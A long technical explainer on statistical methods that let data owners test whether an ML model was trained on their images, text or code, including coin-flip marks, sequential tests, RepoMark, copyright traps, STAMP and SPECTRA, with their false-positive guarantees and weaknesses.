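- False positive rate for one document or for the collection: at most α + d, where α is the intended rate
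- False discovery rate of the list: at most q + d

If d is 0.03, a 5% test has a false positive rate of at most 8%. But d describes all the scores together, so small differences in individual documents add up. Suppose that 2% of the disputed non-members have some feature, such as an old page layout, that noticeably changes the score and that no calibration document shares. Then d is 0.02 for one document but can reach 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 0.45, for 30 documents, which makes the bound almost useless. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound, but the auditor can't measure d without knowing which disputed documents are non-members.

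Small mismatches have visible effects. When Niu and colleagues put more long answers into the calibration set for a collection of medical questions and answers, the false discovery rate rose above its 10% target in collections where 10% of the records were members.

An owner can create exchangeable documents by choosing at random which ones to publish. A newspaper could prepare 200 articles and publish a random 100, though it would then have to keep the other 100 private. If the published articles had no influence on the rest of the web, a model that wasn't trained on them would not tend to score either group higher, and the energy test would keep its stated error rate. Unlike the blogger's passages, the articles would be both the units the owner randomizes and the units the test counts.

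## Randomly chosen marks verified by a membership score

A newspaper that writes 200 articles and publishes a random 100 gets a sound test, but half its articles go unpublished. *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) gives the same kind of guarantee while letting the owner publish every item. The owner flips a coin to decide which of two nearly identical versions of each item to publish.

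### Two versions and a coin

For a photograph, the procedure is:

1. The owner designs a mark, here a faint pattern of changes to the pixels.
2. The owner makes one version by adding the mark to the photograph and another by subtracting it.
3. The owner flips a fair coin to choose a version, publishes that one and keeps the other secret.
4. When a suspect model appears, the owner computes the membership score of both versions. The pair counts as a win if the published version scores higher.

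Huang and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Within that limit, they search for the pattern that makes an existing image-recognition network respond most differently to the two versions, because a model can favour the published version only if it can distinguish the two. The owner doesn't need to know how a developer will label the photograph or what kind of model they will train.

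Suppose the developer never trained on the photograph, and the model scores the "plus" version at 0.7 and the "minus" version at 0.4. By the rank lemma, the chance of a win is one half, and it would still be one half if the scores were 0.01 and 0.99. Huang and colleagues count a tie as a loss, which can only lower an innocent developer's chance of winning.

This argument holds whatever the score measures. If the score simply measured brightness, the brighter version would always score higher, but the coin would have published that version only half the time. The published version would also score higher in half the pairs when the developer did train on the data, so the owner would learn nothing. A poor score therefore reduces the power of the test but doesn't raise its false positive rate (FPR). The difficulty, date and format of an item, which caused problems in passive audits, can't cause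 false accusations here because the coin flip doesn't depend on them.

In one experiment, the classifier returned only a label, and the researchers did not know the images' correct labels. When they queried a single copy of each image, the averaged-entropy score was zero for every image, so every pair tied. The test failed to detect the data's use in any of 20 runs against models that had trained on it. When they queried two copies of each image, the test detected the data's use in all 20 runs.

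If the developer trained on the photograph, the published version should score higher than the unpublished one more than half the time. The margin may be small because the two versions are so alike that training on one also raises the score of the other. Both may look like members when scored separately, but the test uses only the difference between their scores.

### Counting wins

Under the null hypothesis, the number of wins is distributed like the number of heads in fair coin flips. With 100 pairs, the probability of 59 or more wins is about 0.044, so 59 wins is enough to reject the null hypothesis at an FPR of 5%. With 58 wins, the p-value is about 0.067, which is not enough.

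This binomial test assumes that the pairs are independent. Unlike the blogger's passages, the pairs meet this assumption even if all the photographs come from one wedding, because the only randomness that matters is in the coin flips, and the owner flips a separate coin for each photograph.

Power depends on how often the published version wins when the developer has used the data:

| Chance of winning each pair | 100 pairs (59 wins needed) | 1,000 pairs (527 needed) | 10,000 pairs (5,083 needed) |
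|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (data not used) | 4.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| 53% | 14% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 62% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The first row gives the false positive rate (FPR), which stays below 5% however many pairs the owner has, unlike in a comparison with mismatched held-out data.

### Stopping early

Testing every pair can be expensive. If the owner queries 16 altered copies of each version, 5,000 photographs take 160,000 queries. An owner would prefer to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but repeating the binomial test along the way breaks its guarantee. Suppose the owner tests at a 5% level after 5 pairs, again after 8 and again after 11:

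| Pairs so far | Wins needed | FPR of this test alone | Chance of a false accusation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 9 | 3.3% | 6.3% |

An owner who could keep adding pairs and testing forever would eventually accuse every innocent developer.

Huang and colleagues solve this with a method from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*. The owner tests the pairs in random order and keeps a running range for the total number of wins that all the pairs would give:

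1. Give every possible total, from 0 to the number of pairs, the same starting weight.
2. After each pair, update the weights by Bayes' rule, so that totals that fit the results gain weight and the others lose it.
3. Exclude any total whose weight has fallen to a fraction α of its starting value or less.

For the true total, the starting weight divided by the current weight stays at 1 on average throughout the test. A nonnegative quantity with this property has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. The chance that the range ever excludes the true total is therefore at most α, however often the owner looks. In an example by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 61 draws from an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls were enough to conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls were green.

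The owner accuses the developer once the whole range lies at or above a threshold. For 5,000 pairs, an FPR of 5% and an α of 2.5%, Huang and colleagues' theorem gives a threshold of 2,638 wins. If the published version wins the first ten pairs, the weight of a total of 2,637 falls to about 1.8% of its starting value. This is below α, so the range excludes that total and every lower one, and the owner can stop. After nine straight wins, the weight would still be 3.1% of its starting value, and the owner would have to continue.

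A false accusation can happen in two ways:

- The coins fall so luckily that the true total really is 2,638 or more.
- The true total is lower, but the range wrongly excludes it.

The theorem allows 2.5% for a wrong range and another 2.5% for lucky coin flips. The range can be wrong at most 2.5% of the time, but the chance of coin flips this lucky is only about 1 in 20,000, so the true FPR is at most barely above 2.5%. This caution makes the test harder to pass for owners with little data. With 100 pairs, the threshold is 71 wins, compared with 59 for a single binomial test. A photographer with 100 pictures would do better to query all of them and run the binomial test once.

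Huang (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems*, calls this kind of guarantee "anytime-valid" because the owner may keep gathering evidence and stop at any time. The guarantee covers stopping early in one audit of one model, but not restarting the audit.

### Image classifiers

Huang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 training images in 200 classes. They gave the owner a random 10% of the training images, marked them, and trained a classifier on the full set. In each setting they ran 20 experiments with a bound of 5% on the FPR. When the developer used all the owner's published images, the test detected it in 20 of 20 runs on each image set:

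| Image set | Owner's images | Classifier accuracy | Change due to marks (percentage points) | Pairs tested before stopping | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.64% | −0.05 | 1,100 to 2,325 | 35,000 to 74,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 74.29% | −0.76 | 95 to 300 | 3,000 to 9,600 |
| TinyImageNet | 10,000 | 59.13% | −0.16 | 130 to 670 | 4,200 to 21,000 |

The lower figures are for classifiers that return probabilities, and the higher ones are for those that return only labels. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, an audit would cost about $4 to $110. CIFAR-10 took the most queries because its classifier memorised its training images less than the others did.

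When the developer used none of the owner's images, the test produced no false positives in 20 runs. This is weak evidence of a low FPR, because a test with a true FPR of 14% would also produce none in 20 runs about 5% of the time. Showing by experiment alone that the FPR is below 5% would have taken 59 runs without a false positive, so the assurance of a low FPR comes from the coin flips used to choose the marks.

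On CIFAR-100, with probabilities available, lowering the bound from 5% to one in a million raised the number of pairs queried from about 95 to 445, and the test still detected use in all 20 runs. A comparison with held-out data would need about a million calibration records to reach a p-value of one in a million.

Weaker marks made detection harder. With pixel changes of at most 2 instead of 10, the test succeeded in 20 of 20 runs on CIFAR-100 when the classifier returned probabilities, but in only 11 or 12 when it returned labels. The owner doesn't need a network to choose the marks. With each pixel changed up or down by 10 at random, the test still succeeded in 20 of 20 runs, but it required up to about three and a half times as many pairs.

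The owner's share of the training set matters more. When the owner's images made up 1% of the training set, the test detected them from labels alone in 8 of 20 runs on CIFAR-10 and 20 of 20 on CIFAR-100. *Anonymity Unveiled* tested Huang and colleagues' software with only 0.1% of the data marked, and detection fell to 20% with probabilities and 5% with labels. A photographer whose pictures are a tiny part of a web-scale collection is closer to this case than to the 10% case. However, several owners can mark their data without interfering with each other. When ten owners each supplied a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training set and audited independently, all 200 of their audits over 20 runs succeeded.

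A developer might try to defeat the test by limiting what the model reveals, but returning only the highest probability barely helped. Huang and colleagues also tried a defence that detects nearly identical images and gives them the same answer. It failed because the owner queries randomly cropped copies, which differ too much for the defence to match.

These classifiers trained on every image 80 times, so the near-perfect results say little about models that see most of their training data once.

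### An image encoder, Llama 2 and CLIP

The coin flip works with any score, so the owner can use the same test to audit other kinds of model by changing the score. Huang and colleagues tried three other kinds.

A visual encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use, and a developer can train one without labels. Its outputs for different crops of an image tend to be more alike if the image was in the training data, so the researchers used this similarity as the score. They detected use in 19 of 20 runs on CIFAR-10 and in all 20 on each of the other two datasets. Detection took far more evidence for the encoder than for the classifiers, with an average of 3,560 of the owner's 5,000 pairs on CIFAR-10, or about 456,000 queries at 64 crops per version.

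The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, Meta's family of language models, on 10,000 short texts, 1,000 of which belonged to the data owner. The owner had two rewordings of each of those 1,000 texts and published one. Each rewording's score was its negative loss under the model. Before fine-tuning, the test detected use in none of 20 runs. After one pass over the data, it detected use in all 20 runs on each of three text collections, and needed about 290 to 390 pairs to do so. After three passes it needed about 12. With 1,000 pairs in total, the test can't detect use before the 11th pair, and does so then only if the published rewording has scored higher in all 11, so after three passes the published rewording was scoring higher almost every time.

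The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images to captions, on 25,000 captioned photographs, of which the owner had marked 2,500. The score measured how well the model matched an image to its caption. After one training pass, the test detected use of the data in all 20 runs with about 1,750 image-caption pairs. After three passes, it needed about 300.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and CLIP on marked data, but nobody tested whether marks would be detectable in the much larger datasets used to pretrain these models. They expect the method to carry over, since large models also memorise training data. The OLMo 2 experiment, in which the loss had an AUC of only 0.519, suggests that it would need many more pairs. If the membership score favoured the published version in 52% of pairs, an owner would need about 3,900 pairs for an 80% chance of detection at a 5% FPR.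 The comparison is rough, because the OLMo 2 pairs were different documents. Two versions of the same document differ less in difficulty, which makes detection easier, but they also share most of the trace that training leaves, which makes it harder.

### A hundred versions of one program

A test that compares two versions of each item is of little use to an owner with few items. A single pair gives a p-value of 0.5 at best, and the published version has to rank first in five straight pairs to get below 0.05. Making more versions of each item gives the owner more evidence per item. If the published version ranks first among 100, that item alone gives a p-value of 0.01.

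*RepoMark* applies this to code repositories, many of which contain only 10 to 50 files. The mark is the name of a variable, which programmers can change without affecting what the program does. The software works like this:

1. It finds a local variable whose name surprises a code-writing language model when it first appears in the file.
2. It lists 100 alternative names that the same model considers about equally likely.
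3. It picks one name at random, renames the variable throughout the file, and leaves the rest of the list unpublished.
4. In an audit, it ranks the 100 names by their loss under the suspect model and records the rank of the published name.

In one example, the software renamed a variable from "task" to "thread". It looks for surprising names because a predictable one, such as "i" for a counter, has few alternatives that look equally natural. It places at most one mark in every 100 lines, and an average file gets about three.

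If the developer did not train on the file, the published name is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The auditor adds up the ranks of all the marks, and a low total suggests that the developer used the repository. With 12 marks, the total for a developer who did not use it averages 606 with a standard deviation of 100, so a 5% test rejects the null hypothesis at about 440 or less. RepoMark computes the exact distribution of the total instead of using a normal approximation. The bound on false positives also holds when a file contains several marks, because the random choice from each list of names is unrelated to how a model that was not trained on the file ranks that list, whatever names the software chose earlier in the file.

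Suppose the published name ranks 30th for all 12 marks. Its ranks sum to 360, which gives a p-value below 1%. With only two versions of each file, a published version with the same advantage would rank first in about 70% of the pairs, or eight or nine out of 12. That is too few for a test at the 5% level, which requires ten.

On a code model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on each file twice, RepoMark detected 92.44% of the repositories used in training at a 5% FPR. Huang and colleagues' two-version test, with the same renaming method, detected 53.79%. Most of the improvement came with the first 20 versions. Passive tests did much worse, even with thresholds set on known members and non-members. Dataset inference detected 18.68% of the repositories, and the plain loss detected 2.53%, below the 5% expected from guessing. RepoMark detected 73.79% of repositories with ten files and all of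 those with 50 or more.

The renaming changed 3.61 tokens per 100 lines on average and hardly affected the trained model's ability to write code. RepoMark needs the model's probabilities, which commercial services often hide, so its designers expect courts to order the services to release them. An audit of a codebase the size of React, a library for building websites, would cost less than $120 at commercial prices.

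Huang, Gong and Reiter (2025), in *Instance-Level Data-Use Auditing of Visual ML Models*, extended their method to individual images. They used it to check two "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget particular training records without retraining from scratch. Neither method removed the records' influence from image classifiers and CLIP models, even when it reduced the model's usefulness by 10.33%. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* replaces the membership score. Its marks are pairs of invisible characters, a "cue" and a "reply", and the auditor prompts the model with the cue to see whether it produces the reply. Comparing the result with replies that the owner never published bounds the FPR in the same way.

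### Conditions on the draw

The guarantee holds only if the owner chooses which version to publish by coin flip. Suppose that a photographer always publishes the sharper of the two versions, and that a model not trained on the photos gives the sharper one a higher membership score in 60% of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the photographer would falsely accuse the developer more than 99.9% of the time.

*VICTOR*, the marking method for videos, uses a reference set instead of random choice. The owner publishes altered versions of some videos and keeps the originals private. For a reference set of similar videos, the owner publishes the originals and keeps the altered versions private. The reference set provides the threshold for the test. If the reference videos behave differently from the first group for reasons unrelated to training, the threshold is wrong, and using more videos doesn't correct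 it.

The draw must also have no effect on the rest of the training data. Faint pixel changes are nearly as safe as the hidden string that Zhang and colleagues propose, because nobody will write about them. But if a fan site reposts a marked photograph and the developer scrapes the fan site, the published version will tend to get a stronger membership score than the unpublished versions, even if the developer never visited the photographer's page. The test rejects only the hypothesis that the model is unrelated to the owner's draw. For a photograph, this almost always means that the developer trained on some copy of it, but for a reworded sentence, a quotation in someone else's article might be enough.

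If a hidden version leaks and a developer trains on both versions, the model will prefer neither, so the owner's test loses power but the risk of a false accusation does not rise. The audit can cause a leak, since the owner has to send the hidden versions to the developer's service. An owner who expects to audit later models could hold back some of the pairs.

### Testing again until it works

Each new attempt increases the chance that an innocent developer is accused. An owner can make extra attempts in several ways, and the sequential test protects against only one of them, checking the results after every pair.

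An owner who tries several scores is more likely to make a false accusation. With 20 independent scores, each tested at a 5% level, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 64%. Real scores resemble each other, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%. The owner can keep it to 5% by choosing one score before seeing any results on the marked pairs, or by dividing the 5% among the scores.

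An owner could also rerun the sequential test in different random orders until one leads to an accusation. Ten straight wins at the start are enough. If a model that was not trained on the dataset prefers the published version in exactly 2,500 of 5,000 pairs, a random order has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting with ten wins. An owner who tried 1,000 orders would have a more than 60% chance of finding one that worked. Huang and colleagues therefore say that the owner should not be free to choose the random seed, which determines the order.

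Owners may also want to audit each new model or each new release of their data. RepoMark's bound on false accusations applies to each audit separately. Over twelve monthly audits at 5% each, the chance of accusing an innocent developer at least once could be as high as 60%. Running each audit at one-twelfth of 5%, about 0.42%, would keep that chance at or below 5%, even if the results depend on one another. On CIFAR-100, a bound of 0.1% took only about twice as many pairs as a bound of 5%, so the stricter test would be practical there.

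An owner cannot correct for the number of other owners running the same kind of test. If 1,000 owners whose data a developer never used each ran a test with a 5% false positive rate, up to 50 of them would be expected to get a positive result. A judge who sees only one of those 50 cases cannot know about the other 950 owners, so courts have good reason to require a rate much lower than 5%.

### Letting a third party check

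Without a record from before publication, others must take the owner's word that a coin chose the published version. A dishonest owner could invent the hidden versions after seeing the model. For each photograph, the owner could make ten alternatives, query the model on all of them, and present the lowest-scoring one as the hidden version. The published version would then score higher than the supposed hidden version about 91% of the time, even if the model had not been trained on the photographs.

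Huang and colleagues propose that the owner deposit a cryptographic commitment with a third party before publishing. The owner combines both versions of every item with a secret random number and computes a hash, a short string that would change if the files did. The owner therefore can't substitute different files later, and no one can learn the hidden versions from the hash. In a dispute, the owner hands over the files and the secret number, and the third party recomputes the hash and runs the test on the model. The random seed for the order of testing can be a hash of the commitments, which stops the owner from trying different orders.

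This proves that the hidden versions existed in time, but not that the coin was fair. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in methods for proving that a rival has stolen a model. Even if the accuser had to deposit a timestamped commitment to the evidence before the accused model existed, a dishonest accuser could win by committing to images with tiny changes designed to mislead any model trained for the same task. This worked against every method they tested and against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. An owner of marked data might similarly design one version of each photograph to score well under almost any model, publish that version every time, and claim that the coin had chosen it.

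The remedy is to let something outside the owner's control make the choice. Deriving the coin flips from the hash of the commitment is not enough, because the owner could change the secret number and recompute the hash until the flips looked favourable. With 1,000 photographs and a million attempts, the owner could expect to find a set of flips that published the favoured version about 575 times, well above the 527 wins needed at a 5% level. The owner can instead use a public random number that nobody knows until after the deposit, such as the result of a national lottery:

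1. The owner makes both versions of every item, labels them 0 and 1, and deposits a timestamped commitment to the labelled list.
2. The next lottery draw, put through a rule that the owner included in the deposit, gives a 0 or 1 for each item.
3. The owner publishes the versions that the draw selected.
4. In a dispute, the third party checks the files against the commitment and the published versions against the draw, and then runs the test.

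The third party doesn't have to trust the owner's designs for the marks. Even if the owner has made one version of every photograph to score higher on any model, the random draw will choose that version for publication only about half the time.

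## Marked text verified by perplexity

A coin-flip audit needs two versions of each item that a model can tell apart and a reader can't. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and the owner can shift each slightly. An article allows far fewer unnoticeable changes, because changing one letter produces a misspelling. Names, figures and quotations have to stay as they are, and only some of the remaining words have a synonym that fits.

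Thirty words with two acceptable choices each allow more than a billion versions of a text, but those versions share nearly all their tokens, so the gap that the audit measures is small. Bigger changes would widen the gap, but readers notice them and search engines index them. Code is easier to mark because programmers can rename variables freely, and RepoMark relies on this. Early marks for ordinary prose mostly left the wording unchanged.

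### Random strings and look-alike letters

In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) append the same string of random characters to every document in a collection. A publisher could hide the string in the code of its webpages. To audit a model, the owner computes the model's loss on the string alone and on many fresh strings drawn the same way. If the developer never trained on the collection, the published string is one more random draw, and the rank lemma applies.

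They trained small models on parts of the Pile to see what makes a string easy to detect. Adding a string to more documents lowered the model's loss on it, but with little gain beyond about 200 documents. Longer strings were also easier to detect. The loss on a long string is an average over more tokens, so it varies less from one fresh string to the next, and the same drop in loss is easier to distinguish from chance.

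Wei and colleagues ran their largest test on BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights. Nobody had planted marks in its training data, but the data included Stack Exchange posts containing hashes, which look like random strings. The test reliably detected hashes that appeared at least 90 times in the data. Some 128-character hashes were more than ten standard deviations from the average after only 12 appearances, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100. Two long hashes gave weak results despite appearing many times, because all the repeats were in one document. An owner should therefore spread a string across many pages.

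A simple filter for gibberish would remove these strings. Their other mark replaces some letters with characters from other alphabets that look identical on screen, choosing the replacements at random for each distinct word. The swaps change how software processes the text. In one of their examples, the word "have" goes from one token to four, and a search for "have" may no longer find it. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) found that swapping letters in trivia test questions lowered the accuracy of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 from 68.9% to 44.3%. A developer can also undo the mark by mapping every look-alike back to the standard letter.

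### Copyright traps

Mapmakers have long added fictitious streets to their maps to catch people who copy them. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same with books. They had a language model write short passages unrelated to the books, and inserted one passage at random places in each book, up to 1,000 times. The books then went into the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. Their best score compared CroissantLLM's loss on a trap with the loss of a reference model. Its AUCs were:

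| Trap length | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the setting in the bottom right corner, a 100-token trap repeated 1,000 times, is much use. It adds 100,000 tokens to a book, more than doubling the length of the average book in the collection, which had 98,000. Even then, if the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.748 would mean detecting about 8% of the trapped books at an FPR of 1%. Two passive tests did no better than chance on books without traps, with AUCs of 0.513 and 0.524.

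Ninety copies were enough for detection in BLOOM, but 100 copies barely helped detect most traps in CroissantLLM. The models' sizes probably explain much of the difference. BLOOM was trained on about two tokens per weight and CroissantLLM on about 2,300, so CroissantLLM had far less room to memorise any one passage. The copies of each trap were also all in one book, like those of the two long hashes that gave weak results in BLOOM.

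An online publisher can hide a passage 1,000 times across its articles, which a novelist can't do in a book. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible element of a webpage and confirmed that the crawler software behind Common Crawl collected it. Developers usually remove only duplicate documents, which leaves traps in place, but removing repeated passages would delete them. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) plants altered copies of one trap, which a filter for exact duplicates would miss.

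The AUCs above don't bound the rate of false accusations. An owner could get such a bound by generating 100 traps with the same software, publishing one at random and keeping the other 99 unpublished for comparison.

### Published and private rewordings

STAMP, the method of Rastogi and colleagues, puts the mark in the wording itself:

1. A language model rewords each document several times. For each version, a secret key determines which words the software makes slightly more likely, so the versions lean towards different vocabulary.
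2. The owner publishes the version made with one randomly chosen key and keeps the others private.
3. To audit a model, the owner computes the perplexity of every version. For each document, the difference d is the perplexity of the published version minus the average perplexity of the private ones.
4. The owner clips the most extreme 5% of the differences, so that a few odd documents can't decide the result.
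5. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the average of d is below zero, using t = (mean of d) / (standard deviation of d / √n) for n documents.

Pairing removes the variation in difficulty between documents. Suppose that training lowers the perplexity of 1,000 published questions by 0.5 on average, that perplexity varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30, and that d, the difference in perplexity between the published and private versions of a question, has a standard deviation of 5. The paired test gives t = −0.5 / (5 / √1,000) = −3.2 and a p-value of about 0.0008. An unpaired test of the 1,000 published versions against 1,000 private ones would have a standard error of 1.34 and a p-value of about 0.35.

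The main experiment used benchmarks, the sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models. Rastogi and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and reworded them with a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. They mixed the published versions into web text for a total of 6.7 billion tokens, and continued training a Pythia model with 1 billion weights on the result. Every question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the tokens. The p-values were:

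| Test | TriviaQA | ARC-C | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | 0.00012 | 0.00028 | 0.00070 | 0.0000066 |
| STAMP without secret keys | 0.02 | 0.0051 | 0.02 | 0.0014 |
| STAMP without pairing | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| PaCoST | 0.0016 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Dataset inference, private rewordings held out | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Dataset inference, other questions held out | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

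Dataset inference here means the 2024 method that uses many membership scores. PaCoST, an earlier test, compares a model's confidence on the original question with its confidence on a reworded one. That comparison is unfair because language models tend to be more confident on text written by language models. A classifier that used only word counts distinguished the originals from their rewordings with an AUC of at least 0.83 on three of the four benchmarks. It distinguished published from private rewordings with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.57.

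Five ordinary scores, including perplexity, zlib and Min-K%, had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.52 for separating the published versions from the private ones. This is compatible with STAMP's tiny p-values. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, the p-value implies an average difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the published version had the lower perplexity for about 55% of the questions. A difference this small is useless for judging one question, but it is strong evidence when averaged over 1,000 questions.

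About 600 questions were enough for p-values near 0.001 on every benchmark, and using more than five private versions made little difference. The test also worked on other kinds of text. For 500 research paper abstracts, the p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹², while dataset inference reached 0.05 at best. For 44 newsletter posts, with each paragraph counted as a separate document, it was 0.0024.

The training run was short by commercial standards. OLMo 2 trained on about 4 trillion tokens before its late stage, some 600 times as many as this experiment used. STAMP's p-values got weaker as the researchers added web text, though they changed little between 4 and 6 billion tokens.

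Other researchers have got weaker results from STAMP. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Perturb Your Data*, ran it on a Pythia model with 410 million weights, using up to 500 documents per collection. At a threshold of 0.05, it detected two of the four collections they had trained the model on. For Wikipedia articles, the p-value was 0.17 for the model trained on them and 0.03 for a model that was not. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, used a smaller model for the rewording and fine-tuned four models on three benchmarks. The median p-value was below 0.05 for seven of the twelve pairs of model and benchmark.

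### What the random key guarantees

Under the null hypothesis, the suspect model doesn't depend on which key the owner drew. This part of STAMP's guarantee is exact, but it provides very little evidence on its own. If the owner made six versions of the whole collection and published one at random, a model not trained on the collection would give the published version the lowest average perplexity one time in six, so the smallest exact p-value is 1/6.

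The jump from 1/6 to 0.0000066 comes from the t-test, which treats the 1,000 questions as independent evidence. They would be independent if the owner had drawn a separate key for each question, but in the experiment one key determined the published version of a whole benchmark. If that key favoured words that a model predicts easily, the published version would have slightly lower perplexity on many questions. Adding questions would then make the false accusation more likely.

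To check for false positives, Rastogi and colleagues ran STAMP on five models that had not seen the marked texts, with six collections for each model. The 30 p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.94. They also reworded new questions with the same public keys and tested the model that had trained on the old questions. Those p-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.73, so the test wasn't just reacting to the vocabulary that a key favours.

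The 30 results without a false positive amount to only about six independent trials, because the p-value seems to depend more on the draw of the key than on the model. All five models gave p-values above 0.5 on TriviaQA and below 0.4 on ARC-C. A test with a true FPR of 39% would produce no false positives in six independent trials about 5% of the time. When Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang redrew the keys many times on models that had not trained on the data, STAMP's FPR could exceed its stated level.

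Clipping is the other approximation, and it can cause a false positive. In an extreme invented case, a model that wasn't trained on the dataset gives a difference of −1 on 95 documents and +19 on the other five, so the average is zero. If the owner caps the top 5% at the next highest value, every difference becomes −1 and the test wrongly indicates that the model was trained on the dataset. Real differences are much less lopsided, and clipping at both ends would do less harm, but the t-test's p-value doesn't account for the clipping.

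STAMP's design allows one solution to both problems. The owner randomly chooses which version to publish, separately for each document, and records the choices before release. In an audit, the owner repeatedly picks one version of each document at random, treats it as the published one, and reruns the whole calculation, including the clipping. If only 9 of 9,999 reruns give a t as low as the real one, the p-value is 10/10,000, or 0.001. This p-value is exact however skewed the perplexities are. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang use the same reasoning when they compare the secret key with the other keys they could have drawn.

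### Paraphrases chosen by a scoring model

STAMP's owner has to control how a language model picks each word, which commercial services rarely allow. SPECTRA, the method of Shetty and colleagues at JPMorgan, needs only ordinary paraphrases:

1. A language model writes ten paraphrases of each document.
2. A scoring model that has not trained on the text computes the Min-K%++ score of the original and of each paraphrase.
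3. The owner picks one paraphrase at random, strongly favouring those that score close to the original, and balances the picks so that about as many score above it as below.
4. In an audit, the owner divides the published version's score by the original's, once under the suspect model and once under the scoring model. A paired t-test checks whether the ratio is lower under the suspect model.

Min-K%++ scores are negative, and a text's score rises towards zero as a model trains on it. If the scoring model gives −2.1 for the published version and −2.0 for the original, the ratio of the first score to the second is 1.05. If a suspect model gives −1.9 and −2.0, the ratio is 0.95, which suggests that its developer trained it on the published version.

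Shetty and colleagues continued training a Pythia model with 410 million weights on 5 billion tokens, including four small marked collections. SPECTRA gave these p-values:

| Collection | Model trained on it | Model not trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.02 |
| Wikipedia | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.02 |
| Hacker News | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.59 |
| Scientific papers | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.003 |

The results in the first column are far stronger than STAMP's on the same kinds of text, and 100 to 150 documents were enough to get below the researchers' threshold of 0.0001. But in the second column, where the text was not used for training, three of the four results would still count as evidence of training at a 5% level. If the four were independent, a valid test would produce that many false positives about once in 2,000 tries. Three of five other models that could not have trained on the scientific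 papers also had p-values below 0.05 on them.

The strict threshold avoids accusing anyone here, but it doesn't make the FPR 0.01%. The null hypothesis is that two different models give the same average ratio, which need not be true even if neither was trained on the dataset. In a pooled test, a small systematic difference between them becomes more significant with more data. The p-value of 0.003 came from 216 papers, and with 864 papers and the same difference it would be about 2 × 10⁻⁸. When the researchers picked paraphrases completely at random, the untrained model had a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on Wikipedia. When they replaced Min-K%++ with the plain loss, it had a p-value of 10⁻⁵³ on Hacker News.

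SPECTRA could have an exact test because the owner chooses each paraphrase at random. The owner would keep all ten paraphrases, repeat the selection many times with the same rule, and count how often a new set scores as well under the suspect model as the published set. The published t-test doesn't use this randomness and relies on the scoring model instead.

Shetty and colleagues also reported that the Min-K%++ score identified single documents after training with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.86. At an FPR of 1%, it detected 24% of the Hacker News threads but only 4.2% of the Wikipedia articles, 7.2% of the PubMed abstracts and 9.3% of the scientific papers. A publisher could use SPECTRA to argue that a developer used its collection, but not to show which articles were in the training data. Even these detection rates may be too high if the non-members were in their original wording, since part of the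 difference in scores would then come from the paraphrasing model.

### Rarer synonyms

In *LexiMark*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) make a lighter change to the text so that ordinary membership scores work better. Their software finds the five rarest words in each sentence, skipping names and function words, and replaces each with an even rarer synonym if one fits. For example, "quick" becomes "speedy" and "lazy" becomes "sluggish". They reasoned that models memorise surprising words more readily, and Min-K%++ is computed from those words.

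They tested it by fine-tuning language models on marked texts for one pass, then comparing the scores of these texts with those of marked texts they had left out. For the 7-billion-weight version of the first LLaMA model, the results with and without the mark were:

| Texts | AUC, unmarked | AUC, marked | TPR at 5% FPR, unmarked | TPR at 5% FPR, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book excerpts | 0.732 | 0.959 | 18.3% | 84.3% |
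| Wikipedia | 0.631 | 0.730 | 12.4% | 19.7% |
| Company emails | 0.656 | 0.698 | 11.0% | 19.4% |

For the book excerpts, a t-test needed six marked members and six marked non-members to reach an average p-value below 0.05, compared with 40 of each without the mark. Replacing random words with random synonyms also helped, but less.

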